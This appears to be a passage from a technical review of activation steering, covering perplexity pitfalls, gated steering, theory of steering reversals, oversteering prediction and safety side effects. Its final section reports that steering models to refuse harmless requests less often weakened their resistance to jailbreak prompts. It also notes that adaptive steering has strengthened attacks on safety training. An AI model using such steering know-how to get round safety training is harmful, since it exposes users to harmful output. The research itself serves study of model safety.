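Zhang and colleagues report two measures of text quality, both computed with Llama 2 13B Chat. Their perplexity measure scores the prompt and reply together, and their fluency measure scores the reply alone. Lower is better for both. With GCAV-Output on the most toxic prompts, perplexity rose from 13.7 to 21.3, which suggests damage, but the fluency score improved slightly from 74.9 to 71.8. ActAdd did worse than the unsteered model on both measures, with a perplexity of 34.1 and a fluency score of 100.3.

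Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where a token's surprise is −ln of its probability. Because it uses an average, perplexity is sensitive to the length of the reply. Suppose the first token has a surprise of 10, because the scoring model has no context for it, and every later token has a surprise of 2. A five-token reply then has an average surprise of 3.6 and a perplexity of 37, while a fifty-token reply has an average of 2.16 and a perplexity of 8.7.

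Scoring the prompt along with the reply provides the missing context, but it also includes the prompt's tokens in the average. If the prompt is strange, its tokens raise the average, and a long, bland reply lowers it more than a short one does. A steering method that changes the length of replies can therefore change the score without changing the quality of the writing.

Repetition has a larger effect. Suppose a ten-token phrase has a surprise of 4 per token the first time and 0.1 per token each time it recurs. Ten copies in a row average 0.49 per token, which is a perplexity of 1.6. Ordinary prose with an average surprise of 2.5 has a perplexity of 12, so the repeated phrase scores far better by this measure.

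Averaging perplexity over replies can also distort the result. If 99 replies have a perplexity of 8 and one broken reply has 2,000, the mean is 28. Averaging the surprise first and then taking the exponential gives about 8.5 for replies of equal length. A few broken replies could explain why GCAV-Output has a perplexity of 21.3 on the most toxic prompts and 6.1 on random ones. Median perplexity, reply length and the share of repeated phrases would together show text quality much more clearly.

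### The same steering with and without a gate

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, come closer to isolating the magnitude. Their method, DSAS, keeps an existing method's direction and multiplies each push by a classifier's probability that the activation is of the unwanted kind. If the existing method adds a vector v with strength λ, the activation h becomes

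h + P(h) · λ · v.

An activation with a probability of 0.9 gets 90 percent of the full push, and one with a probability of 0.02 gets almost none.

Unlike the minimal-change rule, this gate has no target, and its step never exceeds the full push. In the earlier worked example, the three activations had probabilities of 0.9997, 0.73 and 0.018. With a full push of 2.04, the gate would move them by 2.04, 1.49 and 0.04, while the minimal-change rule with a target of 0.1 moves them by 2.04, 0.64 and 0. Above a logit of about 5, the gate applies nearly the full push, so it moves moderately and extremely toxic activations by almost the same amount, whereas the rule's step keeps growing with the logit.

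Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained a gate for each layer on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They steered three models as the models responded to prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The table gives the lowest toxicity, in percent, that each method reached while perplexity rose by no more than 5 percent and accuracy on MMLU exam questions fell by no more than 3 percent.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
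|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference of means, fixed | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference of means, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Classifier direction, fixed | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Classifier direction, gated | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |

The gate lowered toxicity by 1 to 5 points in all six pairs. It also helped on all three models when added to another method that learns a more flexible change to the activations. These results are the clearest evidence for adapting the magnitude, although they test the gate and not the minimal-change rule.

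MERA, which is closer to the minimal-change rule, scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than the fixed push along a classifier direction. Some of that difference may come from how the two methods were trained and tuned. The gated version scored exactly 1.44 points higher than MERA on all three models. Independent runs would rarely agree so closely, so these figures are worth checking.

For toxicity, skipping layers with inaccurate classifiers did not help, so the gate acted at every layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried scaling each layer's push by max(0, 2A − 1), where A is the layer's classifier accuracy, so that the push grows from zero when the classifier is at chance to full strength when it is perfect. This gave about the same trade-off between toxicity and exam accuracy without requiring an accuracy threshold.

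Both quality measures use neutral text. Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts sentences from Wikipedia. The model doesn't write the text being scored, so this avoids the problems with short and repetitive replies. But gated methods such as DSAS barely steer the model on neutral text, so both measures inherently favour them. The results show that DSAS has little effect on harmless inputs, but they don't show whether replies to toxic prompts stay coherent.

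In a demonstration that steered a model away from bananas, the gate preserved text quality on a harmless prompt but not on one that triggered steering. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model with a fixed push wrote about creating an instance of a "User" class in a program. With the gate, it continued the story with an old man who had many children, even though the gate's full push was twice as strong as the fixed one. Given a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the gated model avoided bananas but wrote nonsense about files.

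A model can also score zero on toxicity because steering has broken it. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered the smaller Qwen model at the output of its feed-forward steps, the difference of means brought toxicity to zero with or without the gate. But perplexity rose above 100, and exam accuracy fell below 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options.

The gates are trained on sentence averages but act on single tokens, where a classifier might be unreliable. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested this on 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic posts, the gate scored a marked token higher than an unmarked one in 70 to 76 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. The gate's extra calculation slows generation slightly. The smaller Qwen model generated 26.9 tokens per second without steering, 26.2 with a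 fixed push and 24.9 with the gate. The minimal-change rule needs a similar calculation, so it should slow generation by a similar amount.

### Why effects can reverse

The simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used to derive the cost of steering also explains why the probability of most tokens rises and then falls. In this model, every token belongs to exactly one concept, and the steering vector is a difference of means. For each token z, they define the log-odds M(z) as the average log-probability of z after contexts with the concept, minus the average after contexts without it. It follows from these definitions that steering with strength α changes the token's probability p(z) to

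p_α(z) = p(z) · e^(α·M(z)) / S,

where S is the sum of p(z′) · e^(α·M(z′)) over all tokens z′, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

As α grows, a token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the current probabilities. Steering raises that average, and once the average passes a token's M, the token becomes less likely. Only the tokens with the highest M keep rising in probability, and only those with the lowest M fall throughout.

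Suppose we steer a model toward joy while it chooses among "joyful" (M = 2), "nice" (M = 1) and "table" (M = 0).

| α | "joyful" | "nice" | "table" | Both joy words | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% | 26% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 57% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 87% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 84% | 14% | 3% | 97% | 3.13 |

The probability of "nice" peaks at an α of about 2.25 and then falls, even though steering is meant to encourage the word. The combined probability of the two joy words keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. Beyond the peak, stronger steering makes the text more joyful but less varied, until the model can only repeat one word.

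Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in their model, the target concept as a whole always becomes more likely, and tokens outside it peak in probability earlier than tokens inside it. If a concept contains no token with the highest or lowest M, the formula in their theorem gives it a probability of zero at both extremes, although their discussion describes a return to the unsteered value.

The experiments tested the predictions on eleven models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and sycophancy. Each of 12 prompts was completed 32 times at every strength, and a judge model decided whether the concept was present. The curves of concept presence against strength were mostly S-shaped. In some cases, a dash or a full stop became the most likely next token, and the text degenerated before the concept appeared. In practice, therefore,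 the presence of a whole concept can also stall or reverse.

The measure of damage from steering was cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy levelled off at very high strengths, where the damage was already so great that stronger steering added little.

### Is a smaller push safer?

For one prompt and one direction, the simplified model supports the minimal-change rule, because cross-entropy rises steadily as the push grows.

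Pushes of different lengths are harder to compare across prompts because V in the earlier damage formula, ½ · V · α², varies between prompts. V is the variance of M among the likely next tokens. A push of length 2 does 0.2 damage when V is 0.1, while a push of length 1 does 0.5 when V is 1. The shorter push does more damage because it favours some of the likely tokens much more than others. The minimal-change rule uses only length, so it doesn't account for differences in V.

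Because damage grows with the square of the step, concentrating movement on a few inputs does more damage than spreading the same total evenly. In the worked example, the squares of the rule's three steps add up to 4.6. A fixed coefficient large enough to meet the target for all three inputs would move each by 2.04, for a total of 12.5. Moving each by the rule's average step of 0.89 would give 2.4. If V is the same for all three, the rule therefore does less damage than a fixed coefficient that meets the same targets, but more than one with the same average step. Its advantage depends on whether the prompts furthest from the target need to reach it.

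Cross-entropy can rise even when steering does no damage. If the original text is toxic, a detoxified model should assign it a lower probability. Measuring cross-entropy on harmless text avoids this problem, but it gives little information about the quality of the replies that steering changed the most.

### Predicting whether a push will work

The minimal-change rule chooses its magnitude before the change affects later layers. Fan and colleagues instead measure that effect. They generate up to six tokens with steering, run the same tokens through the unsteered model, and compare the activations at several layers. A set of decision trees then uses these differences to predict whether the full reply will be understeered, successful or oversteered.

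Macro-F1 averages the predictions' F1 scores for the three outcomes (understeering, success and oversteering), and a perfect score is 1. Predictions for difference-of-means vectors scored around 0.80 on concepts used in training and 0.72 on new ones. Predictions for classifier directions scored 0.68 to 0.74 on training concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on new ones. Oversteering was the easiest outcome to recognise, with 87 to 93 percent of cases caught. The most common mistake was predicting understeering when the reply was a success.

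For difference-of-means vectors, more than 75 percent of the predictive information came from the first two tokens. The direction in which steering shifted the activations was more informative than the distance. If later layers turn the shift away from the steering vector, two shifts of the same distance can have different results, which is a problem for any rule that controls only distance. The evidence is somewhat rough because importance scores are hard to interpret when many of the measurements overlap.

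To find a strength for each prompt, Fan and colleagues ranked the candidate strengths by predicted success and generated full replies in that order until the judge accepted one. With up to 20 tries, this found about 98 percent of the successes of a full search while generating about 11 percent as many tokens. It also succeeded on clearly more prompts than using a single coefficient per concept, tuned on training prompts.

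Choosing the magnitude separately for each prompt seems to work better here, but part of its advantage comes from having more attempts. The search counts as a success if any of up to 20 replies passes, while the tuned coefficient gets only one reply per prompt. Giving both approaches a single attempt would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right magnitude.

The minimal-change rule could use such a predictor as a safety check. If, after the first six tokens, the predictor forecasts oversteering, generation could restart with a milder target.

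The dataset also gives mixed evidence on whether classifier directions steer poorly. Across all the strengths tested, they succeeded in 23.2 percent of cases on Gemma and 18.4 percent on Llama, slightly more than the 22.2 and 16.1 percent for difference-of-means vectors. On Qwen they succeeded in 10.7 percent of cases, compared with 18.7 percent for difference-of-means vectors. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Fan and colleagues tried 18 strengths for classifier directions and 45 for difference-of-means vectors.

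On every model, surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer than tone, persona or topic. A better rule for choosing the magnitude may not help much with such concepts if no magnitude works well for them.

### The best strength depends on the task

Adapting the steering magnitude to each input doesn't remove the need to tune for each task. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli et al., 2026) steered LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, toward abstaining when a question has no valid answer. One benchmark pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model answers the first correctly and abstains on the second.

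The table shows the percentage of pairs it got right at different strengths, all at layer 24. In this test, Hasanov and colleagues steered along ordinary activation directions, without a sparse autoencoder.

| Why the question has no valid answer | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 31.3 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
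| The question doesn't fit the image | 53.4 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 40.5 |

A strength of 5 worked best when the correct option was missing, but when the question didn't fit the image, the model scored 13 points lower than it did without steering. A strength of 3 raised scores on all three kinds of question, though its gain when the correct option was missing was less than half as large.

Hasanov and colleagues' main method steers with sparse autoencoder features and uses a gate to adjust the steering strength for each input. Even so, the best full strength was 5 on one benchmark (at layer 24) and 2 on another (at layer 16). Because the layers differ, these values can't be compared directly. On the first benchmark, the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions stayed between 38.2 and 38.7 percent for every strength from 3 to 7, so the exact choice hardly mattered.

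The best target probability for the minimal-change rule probably differs between tasks too.

### Side effects on safety

A steered model can keep good fluency and knowledge scores while becoming less safe. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to refuse such requests less often.

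Steering made the models more helpful on these requests. It had no significant effect on fluency, general knowledge or arithmetic, except for one method that damaged Qwen. The models still refused most plainly harmful requests.

Goyal and Daumé then put the harmful requests inside jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives results for steering along a classifier direction. Its last two columns show the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a separate safety model rated harmless.

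| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests, safe replies | With jailbreak prompts, safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 94 | 97 → 87 | 55 → 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 85 | 60 → 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 97 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 74 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 48 |

Protection against jailbreak prompts fell on every model, as it did with the other four methods. Including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples did not prevent this. Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreak prompts make the activations of harmful requests resemble those of harmless ones, so steering that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer these. Their evidence is a two-dimensional plot of the activations, which leaves out most of the information, but it fits the results.

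The study used fixed coefficients tuned on validation data, so it doesn't show whether adaptive magnitudes would do more or less harm. If a classifier mistook a disguised harmful request for a harmless one, the minimal-change rule would receive the wrong score, and the guarantee about that score would offer no protection. A test of an adaptive rule should therefore include jailbreak prompts, even if its purpose is unrelated to safety. Adaptive magnitudes have also strengthened attacks on the safety training of open-weight models and made the models' output more coherent.
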